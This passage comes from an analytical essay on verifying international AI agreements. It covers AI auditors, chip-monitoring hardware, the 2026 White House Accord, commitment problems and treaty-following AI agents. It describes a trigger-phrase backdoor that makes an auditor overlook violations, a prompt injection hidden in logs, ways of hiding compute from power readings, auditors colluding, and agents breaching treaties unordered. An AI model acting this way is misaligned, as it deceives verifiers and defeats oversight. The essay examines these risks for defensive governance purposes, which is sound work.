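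Finally, A destroys the drives while B watches. This is probably the biggest advantage over human inspectors, who take home everything they remember.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a human version of the same idea, a third party that gets full access and reveals only whether the state is complying. This could remove the trade-off altogether, but only if both sides believe that the third party is impartial and competent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that a mutually trusted AI system could check complicated claims without leaking secrets, but only if AI technology developed favourably. Today's models can read the paperwork, but it is much less clear whether they could withstand a government that is trying to fool them. They could start with less contested jobs, such as confirming to an investor that a company is solvent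 without showing its accounts.

### Why would B trust it?

B can read the auditor's code. Both labs can also compare hashes to confirm that the sealed computer is running the model they approved. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. Software is easier to trust than a radiation detector in this respect, because two copies of a file are identical.

But even if the hash matches, the developer could have biased the model in training, for example to overlook violations whenever a certain phrase appears in the records. A and B could test the auditor on invented records, some containing hidden violations. With four hundred test violations, they could measure a 90% detection rate to within about three percentage points. This would give them a good idea of how often the auditor misses violations through unintentional errors, but it wouldn't reveal sabotage unless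 the test records happened to include the secret phrase.

Each lab could instead supply its own auditor, and both auditors would examine the same records. The labs would then need a rule for when the auditors disagree. If both must agree to raise an alarm, A's auditor can protect A by staying silent. If either can raise one alone, B's auditor can accuse A whenever that suits B. The labs might send a human inspector to examine only the disputed point, but B could then make false accusations to get its people inside A's lab.

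The hardware raises the same worries. *Part III* of a study of secure AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would put a small guarantee processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case, to report on what the chip does or enforce agreed limits. Governments could adapt a commercial design, but many people suspect that the US National Security Agency slipped weaknesses into two American encryption standards, and a backdoor in a chip's physical defences might be even harder to spot. Rivals could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagree.

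Factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slips 1,000 rigged devices into production, inspectors have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 rigged devices, the chance is about 10%, and a thief who wants to copy a powerful model might need only one rigged device.

### What if A lies to it?

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong answer if A gives it forged records, such as a second set of books. A could also try prompt injection, as one entrant in the MIT tournament did, and hide an instruction in its logs for the auditor to report full compliance.

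An agreement can require institution A to file a hash of its logs every day, so that any later changes can be detected. But A could still write false logs from the start. A stronger check is for a verifier to pick pieces of A's declared computing at random, run them again and compare the results. If 2% of the pieces are fake, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. However, A's code and data have to go into the data centre that reruns the work, so both sides have to trust that data centre.

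None of this helps if A does its secret training on chips it never declared, because there are no records to check. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful in such cases, since these methods have worked in other fields and can help check almost any claim. Large secret projects need a lot of people, any of whom could report them, although they may need fewer as AI does more of the work.

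### Counting chips

Physical facts are harder to forge than documents, and in AI the most useful ones concern chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty based on controlling them. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those above 10²², and leave smaller ones alone. It would also find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor their use. The ban would be strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in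 January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Chips could help by reporting their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine.

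Verifiers also have to know what the chips are doing. One method is to account for the chips' time. Suppose A declares 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a banned run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 690,000 chip-hours. If A can show what its chips were doing 95% of the time, the missing 360,000 chip-hours aren't enough for a banned run, but if it can account for only 90%, the missing 720,000 are. If A has ten such clusters and can link them, accounting for 95% of the time still leaves enough for five banned runs.

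Verifiers would like to do this accounting from outside, for example by measuring the chips' electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computing a deceptive operator could hide from such readings. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the readings ruled out practically nothing. An operator who carefully matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including the right to rerun declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. For A's 10,000 chips, 41% would be enough for four banned runs, while 5.9% wouldn't be enough for one. Power readings could therefore be a useful supplement to access, but a poor replacement for it.

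Other papers explore better ways to collect evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current supplied to a newer chip, the H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the data going in and out of a cluster, so the two sides wouldn't need a processor they both trust. The proposal doesn't cover undeclared chips.

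The table shows roughly how ready each method is. The last column lists what the inspected side would have to give up.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Cost to the inspected side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Possible now | Foreign inspectors in its data centres |
| Chips report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering | Little beyond the location |
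| Power and current readings | A limit on hidden computing | Research; power readings are weak alone | Some information about how it uses its chips |
| Rerunning sampled work | Declared work really ran | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Its code and data leave the building |
| Confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner | Approved code ran on secret data | On sale for some AI chips, but doubtful against a determined state | Little, if the hardware is secure |
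| Guarantee processors | A chip kept to agreed rules | Proposed; needs development and international trust | Extra hardware on every chip |

Confidential computing is the closest thing on the market to the auditor's sealed computer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that confidential computing worked on only one AI chip at a time, whereas frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would remove this limit, so the finding may already be out of date. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of a guarantee processor would take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then fit it to existing chips.

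Estimates of the cost of verification are mostly guesses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's, but those figures are only illustrative. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for ordinary inspectors as trivial next to the cost of an arms race, and it is probably trivial for data centres that cost billions too. Leaked secrets are likely to be a bigger problem than the spending, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

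Political obstacles could matter more than technical ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce such agreements, considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. It also leaves out consumer graphics chips, an omission that will matter more as better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing. A treaty would have to keep lowering its computing limits to stay equally strict, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters.

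Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into algorithms, and enforce the restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Compliance would be much harder to verify, because people can develop new ideas without visible infrastructure such as buildings and power lines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how verification might work and warns that such studies could help people evade the restrictions. An auditor of any kind can only report a breach, which is one reason some researchers also want AI agents that would refuse to commit one.

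### The White House Accord

American AI companies are about to try a much milder form of checking. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, keep internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls, and have an independent board committee review the results.

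The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is also to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports a weaker commitment, that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. They have no deadline for finishing an audit.

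President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. If a company loses nothing when an auditor catches it breaking the Accord, *L* is zero, and even certain detection gives the company no reason to comply. *L* is probably somewhat above zero, because a bad audit could embarrass a company and might help anyone suing it.

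The Accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Two companies could then both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may audit, but the objection is sound. An auditor who depends on the company for future work also has a reason to be lenient.

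The Accord does very little to help rivals check on each other. None of the dated commitments requires a company to show its audit to the other five, so OpenAI could pass a demanding audit and Google would have no more reason to slow down than before. The companies could change this without publishing any secrets if they gave all six auditors the same list of questions and shared only the answers.

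## When one side is about to become much stronger

An auditor can confirm that A has kept its promise so far, but not that A will keep it next year. This matters most when A is about to become much stronger. A and B may then agree on every fact, including how strong A will be, and still end up in a conflict that both would rather have avoided.

### Five years of 100 points

Suppose A and B have 100 points to divide each year for five years, or 500 in all. At the start of any year, either side can begin a conflict. The winner gets all the remaining points, and each side takes a one-time loss of 10 points. B has a 0.4 chance of winning now, but A is about to become more capable, which will cut B's chance to 0.1 from next year. Neither side has any secrets.

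If they fight now, B can expect 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 points, and A can expect 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290.

If B waits, it will face a stronger A with 400 points left to divide. A could then expect 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350 from a fight and won't settle for less, so B can get at most 50 over the last four years. If A bargains hard, B will get only 30, which is what B could expect from fighting then. Even if A gives B all 100 points this year, peace is worth at most 150 to B, which is less than B can expect from attacking now.

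Both would gain if A promised B 40 points a year and kept the promise, because B would end up with 200 and A with 300. But once A is stronger, keeping the promise for the last four years earns it 240 points, while a fight earns it 350. A's leaders may intend to keep their word, but B can make the same calculation and has no way to enforce the promise. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

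Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the parties save by not fighting. Here the points that A can secure by fighting rise by 60, from 290 to 350, while peace saves the two sides only 20.

The rule also shows that peace could hold without enforcement if conflict were more damaging or power shifted more slowly. If each side lost 30 points by fighting instead of 10, B would expect 170 from attacking now. A could credibly leave B with 170 in peace, so B would gain nothing by attacking. The next table shows a slower shift, in which B's chance still falls to 0.1 but takes three years to get there. The last two columns show what each side can expect from that year onwards, first in peace and then from a conflict.

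| Year | B's chance of winning | B's share that year | B: peace / conflict | A: peace / conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 82 | 200 / 190 | 300 / 290 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 62 | 118 / 110 | 282 / 270 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 42 | 56 / 50 | 244 / 230 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 12 | 14 / 10 | 186 / 170 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 / 0 | 98 / 80 |

Neither side ever gains by fighting. B gets the same 200 points as it would from the enforceable promise, but A gives B most of them early, when B could still do some damage.

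### When better information doesn't help

Many models of war assume that the two sides would settle if they knew everything about each other. Powell thinks this gives an odd reading of some wars. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and as it learned more, it became surer that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's aims in the east, "I confess that I don't see any way of accommodating him."

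Long civil wars are also hard to blame on ignorance, since after a few years the fighters know each other's strength quite well. This limits what an AI mediator or auditor can do by giving each side better information. If A really is about to become much stronger, an honest report on A's progress gives B a reason to act soon.

### Can the stronger side promise restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it got powerful AI first. The fear is that AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could get its way on everything and stay ahead indefinitely. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses such a lead to threaten another's survival. They aren't sure such a lead is possible, but a government that thinks a rival could gain one might attack to prevent it.

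They describe two obstacles to a believable promise. The first is the power shift itself, because how the United States behaves now, when other countries can push back, may be a poor guide to how it would behave when they can't. The second, which they call "type shift", is that a country's aims can change. The president who makes the promise may have left office by the time it matters, or may want different things once dominance is within reach.

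International relations scholars usually look to costly signals, which are actions that a state would take only if it meant what it said. Suppose A gives up 50 points to make a gesture of goodwill. In the five-year example, an aggressive A gains 110 points by breaking its promise (350 instead of 240), so it would willingly give up 50 first to keep B from attacking. B therefore learns nothing from the gesture. Spreading the loss over several years doesn't help either if A bears it whether or not it later keeps its promise.

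A better signal penalizes A only if A breaks its promise. Here the penalty would have to be at least 110 points. Leaders often create such a penalty by promising in public, which puts their reputations at risk. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other states might have no way to punish a country that had become stronger than them.

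The United States could instead put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would keep it if the United States broke its word. A deposit of 120 points would remove A's reason to cheat. But it's hard to decide when to return the deposit, since A could wait for the refund and then attack. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, and the host country could seize or destroy them after an attack.

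The deposit would have to be enormous, though. If powerful AI also made the prize ten times as large, the temptation to cheat would rise from 110 points to 1,100, and a deposit of 120 would be far too small to prevent it. A might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

The strongest option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that leaves the stronger side unable to trample its rivals, rather than penalizing it for doing so. For example, a country could build only AI systems that can't design new weapons or that refuse to. This would reassure its rivals only if they believed it had no secret system without that limit. The guarantee could also fail if ordinary research produced a dangerous weapon by accident, or if the AI helped build a successor without the limit.

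Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would need a test for whether an attack had happened, and each side would push for a test that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down over a rival's territory, would be easier to agree on because the missile only has to detect its location.

Punishment could be automatic too. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any party could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. It worked against a country much weaker than the ones enforcing it, but here the punishment would have to work against the stronger side.

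Some of the nearer-term ideas are ordinary politics, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Congress could also require that it have a say before any first strike, which would help with the problem of changing presidents. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so similar wording might miss an AI-enabled attack that involved no soldiers and lasted only an afternoon.

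Patell and Guest don't think any one of these measures would be enough, and they accept that even all of them together might fail if a rival were certain the worst would happen.

### How much reassurance is enough?

Real governments are rarely that certain. To fear trampling, a rival has to believe that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to trample the rival. Suppose the rival will attack if it puts the combined chance above 20%. If it is sure of the first two, the United States has to persuade it that the third is less than 20% likely. If it gives each of the first two a 60% chance, the chance of both is 36%, and the third only has to stay below about 56%. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the United States' restraint has to last only until then.

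This is Patell and Guest's best argument, but doubt can also cause attacks. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that a state can often deter a military build-up it can see by threatening to strike first. A hidden build-up is more dangerous, because the state may strike on suspicion. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after Iraq had given up the weapons programmes it was suspected of hiding. So a rival has a reason to wait if it doubts that a decisive lead is possible, but it may not wait if it suspects a secret project to gain one.

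In Patell and Guest's account, views range from those of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect preventive conflict over AI, to those of Burdette and colleagues, who think it unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." On that view, restraint is hopeless and it is safer to stop any country from getting too far ahead. Patell and Guest answer that this overlooks what a country could do to earn trust. Their answer seems fair for small leads but less convincing for a decisive one, where their own analysis finds most signals too weak.

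History gives some support to those who expect peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts large and fast enough to cause a war "exceedingly rare". But a new weapon can shift power much faster than economic growth does, and AI could shift power in both ways.

After 1945, the United States could see that its nuclear monopoly would end, which gave it the clearest motive for a preventive war, but it didn't start one. President Eisenhower did consider the question in 1953, and Powell quotes him worrying that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. The five-year example can include this kind of cost. If B has to spend three points a year on arms to hold A to its promise of 40, B keeps only 185 points, which is less than the 190 it would get by fighting.

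States sometimes attack to stop a power shift, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and Russia do, and a conflict that damaging to both sides leaves a wide bargaining range. But a decisive lead would by definition remove most of the other side's ability to retaliate. In the version of the example where each side loses 30 points from conflict, peace just about holds. If A's loss then drops to zero next year, B can get at most 140 from peace and again prefers a fight worth 170. An all-out war between nuclear powers over AI still seems unlikely, but it is easier to imagine a government sabotaging a rival's data centre, which would be far less damaging.

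### The atomic bomb in 1946

The closest historical test came when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and offered to give them up. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, published a plan. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a ban enforced only by inspectors, because plants that make nuclear fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium, run all the dangerous plants itself, and spread them across many countries. The plan couldn't have prevented a power shift, since a government could still have seized the plants on its territory. But everyone would have known at once, and that government's rivals could have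 turned to the plants on their own territory while it was still building bombs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union relied on its veto because the Americans could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. Five days after Baruch presented the proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counteroffer. The two sides disagreed most sharply about what should happen first.

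| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority takes control of uranium and dangerous plants everywhere | Every country bans atomic weapons |
| Next | The United States shares its knowledge in stages | The United States destroys its bombs within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Last | The United States gives up its bombs, once controls work | Countries work out the details of control |
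| Who takes the risk meanwhile | The Soviet Union, which opens up while the Americans keep their bombs | The United States, which disarms before it can check on anyone |

Each side wanted the other to move first, and neither could guarantee what it would do afterwards. The Americans could have stopped halfway and kept the bombs and the new information about Soviet industry. The Soviets could have watched the Americans disarm and then carried on with their secret project. Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, so the American offer to share knowledge was worth less to the Soviets than the Americans supposed.

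Splitting the exchange into smaller steps might have helped. Powell discusses a result of Fearon's about bargaining over things that are a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the two sides can make a long series of them without fighting. A concession that shifts it suddenly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can lead to war, although Powell finds that the shift has to be fairly large if war remains very destructive. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and could have given them up a few at a time. But a country's first bomb shifts the balance enormously, and nobody could take back the knowledge of how to build one.

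In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a deal was ever possible. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet project, thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) is more critical of Washington and stresses how many officials believed the American monopoly would last for years. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other needed it to take.

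They disagree partly because Baruch's offer required Stalin to open his country to inspection first and give up his veto, which makes it hard to know whether he would have rejected a better offer too. Bernstein's explanation fits the commitment problem best because it doesn't require either side to have acted in bad faith.

### Slowing the shift

The table of the slower decline suggests leaving the eventual balance of power alone and instead changing how quickly it arrives. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted this for automated AI research, though they were more concerned about safety than war. But a small lead can also grow quickly when AI helps to build its successors. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

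In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, and broader rules on the pace of the field. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest model to improve the next one.

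Anthropic itself adopted 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 employees moved to safety work.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Amodei hoped in his September essay that slowing down might give safety research "even an extra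 year or two", which his recommended wait might just achieve but Anthropic's would not. Even these totals are too generous, because a company can keep using its older models for research while it waits.

The gap between 14 days and 60 days gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. If all the labs wait, the leader stays about the same number of months ahead, but its lead in capabilities grows more slowly, and the others have more time to negotiate.

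David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said in September that labs worried about speed could simply slow down without a law, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Telling labs to slow down would be good advice in a stag hunt, but it is much weaker in a prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic's 14 days suggest that even a willing company won't go very far alone. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. That might make labs more careful with their products, but it can't reassure a foreign government that fears for its survival.

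Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to control them and use those rules against competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. But their agreement doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because the leading companies may all benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

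Whether the plan would protect the leading companies depends on its details. Audits and risk assessments favor them, because these cost a small company a larger share of its budget. The waiting period could instead help companies that are behind. Anthropic applies its own waiting period only to models that advance the frontier, and if Congress wrote the law that way, the leader would have to wait while a company well behind it would not.

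*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that slowing AI development would help America's main competitor. Amodei shares some of that worry. He rejects a pause partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep American limits on chip exports while seeking safety cooperation with China. From the Chinese government's point of view, this approach slows the shift in power but still leaves the United States ahead. In the five-year example, B accepts that outcome only because A gives it 82 of the 100 points in the first year.

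## Building the promise into the AI systems themselves

In the five-year example, B couldn't rely on A's promise of 40 points a year, because A's leaders would be free to break it once they were stronger. But if AI agents did most of A's work by then, and A had built them to refuse to help break the promise, B could rely on more than the leaders' good intentions. People can't offer this kind of guarantee, because they can always change their minds and nobody can inspect what they intend, whereas another party can read software before it runs.

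### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) formalized this idea in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that chooses a move, and each program can read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, both could submit a program that chooses to slow down if the other program is identical to it, and to race otherwise.

If both labs submit this program, the texts match and each lab gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets at most 1. Neither lab can gain by switching to another program, even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal. Racing is no longer the better choice, because B's move now depends on which program A submits.

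People already make cruder conditional commitments. In a legal contract, each side commits on condition that the other does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* also gives the example of sellers who promise to match a competitor's price, which can keep all their prices as high as a monopolist's. The sellers benefit at the expense of their customers, who are outside the arrangement.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain many other outcomes, including lopsided ones. Suppose the two programs have B always slow down while A races half the time at random. A then averages 3.5 and B averages 1.5. If B submits a different program to try to do better, A's program races and B gets at most 1. In general, the programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Two parties could therefore keep a bargain this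 way, but they would still have to agree on which bargain to keep.

### When the texts don't match

Exact matching breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs that both follow the matching rule will fail to cooperate if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Even an extra space in one program would have the same effect. Rival governments are also unlikely to run identical software.

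Later versions respond to what the other program does instead of how its text looks. One kind searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) discuss one such program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

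Two such programs can cooperate even though each waits for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", the system can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it can also prove S, and the programs will find that proof if they can search for long enough.

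*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 5%, the program slows down without simulating its rival. Otherwise it simulates how the rival would act against it and copies that action. If the rival runs the same rule, each simulation contains another until one hits the 5% chance and slows down. Every program above it then copies that choice. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

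The table shows what lab A would get from each rule.

| Lab A's rule | B runs an exact copy | B runs the same rule, written differently | B always races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Proof search | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulation, with a 5% chance of slowing regardless | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

A lab that always races against the simulating program averages 1.15, so it gains slightly from the 5% but does much worse than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Simulation gets harder with more players, because each program has to simulate several others, which simulate several more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this "a hydra of simulations". Proof-based programs don't all need the same design, because different ones mostly cooperate with each other, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

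All of this works best with short programs, because nobody can prove much about how a large AI model will behave. Leskelä warns in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that advanced AI systems may be just as opaque to each other. Even with the full wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons, researchers still can't explain most of what it does. Humans' shared evolutionary history helps them judge one another's honesty, but two separately trained AI systems might not have a shared history to rely on.

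AI systems may be able to cooperate to some extent with only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemma experiments with programs that had limited information about their opponents, and found that the programs sustained more cooperation when they knew more. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could collude. For example, if two labs each supplied an AI auditor, auditors that could read each other might learn to overlook both labs' violations.

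### Revealing a secret only to a committed rival

The programs discussed so far have had no private information apart from their own text. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to parties that do have private information. In the paper's example, two countries are close to war, and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is. The other country is strong and could prove it by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences.

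In the 100-point dispute, a tough B expects 30 points from a fight. If B lets the inspectors in, A learns that B is tough and asks for only 68, which leaves B with 32. But if A also learns where the weak point is, a surprise attack there gains A 15 points and costs B 20. B would end up with 12, so it keeps the inspectors out, A asks for 90, and they fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional too. B's program reads A's and releases the information only if A's program demands no more than 68 from a tough B and leaves the weak point alone. A then gets 68, compared with the 50 it would expect from fighting a tough B. If A's program doesn't meet these conditions, B's program reveals nothing and fights.

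They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each party, knowing only its own secrets, expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it. These outcomes include every efficient one, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse. The result doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because the parties here can verify what they are told.

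The conditions are demanding. Each party must be able to read the other's commitments and be sure they will hold. Any information a party discloses must be provably true, and each party must be able to withhold it from a rival whose program doesn't qualify. The parties also need a source of random numbers they all trust, and they must be aiming for the same outcome. When DiGiovanni and Clifton replaced their idealised devices with programs that simulate each other, a cheat could make a small gain. If the programs cooperate unconditionally 1% of the time, that gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

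Showing a rival the code could also reveal the secrets inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AI systems in a sealed box, where they can read each other completely but report only what their programs decide. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. As with the sealed computer for an AI auditor, both sides would have to trust the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for any of this.

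### Treaty-following AI

Legal scholars have proposed building AI agents to obey a written law, which doesn't need such transparent code. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define law-following AI as agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They think the case is strongest for agents that work for governments. Immunity and pardons often protect officials from the courts. Conscience or fear of disgrace may still restrain those officials, but an AI agent built only to do what its government wants would have neither.

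Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, apply the idea to agreements between states. A treaty-following agent generally obeys its state but refuses to do anything that would breach a named treaty, which they call an AI-guiding treaty. It could look like any other treaty or be much longer, with separate rules for a particular military base or undersea cable, because the agents could read all of it. It wouldn't have to be legally binding, as long as the agents treated it as if it were.

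Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that without such a limit, states would end up with "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their state and ignore the law. A henchman might break a treaty without an order because it judged that its state would benefit, and other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Studies that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite found that people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine, and that machines go along with requests to cheat much more often than people do. Treaties already depend partly on human officials who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Henchmen would be less likely to leak, and replacing those officials with ordinary AI agents would make promises less credible.

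Private companies can't sign treaties, but Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest they could bind their agents to a shared code in much the same way. For example, rival labs might build agents that refuse to take part in corporate espionage or sabotage.

### An order the treaty forbids

Suppose A and B have signed a treaty that forbids their AI agents to "interfere with" any data centre listed in an annex. A minister in A, worried that B is pulling ahead, orders an agent to break into B's largest data centre and slow down its training run.

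In the simplest design that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the agent reasons in writing about the order before it acts. It notices a possible conflict with the treaty and finds the data centre listed in the annex. It considers what "interfere" might mean, using the treaty's stated purpose and any rulings on similar cases. Then it estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty and compares this with the most legal risk the treaty allows. If the estimate is 97% and the limit is 10%, the agent refuses. It might suggest something lawful instead, such as asking B for an inspection.

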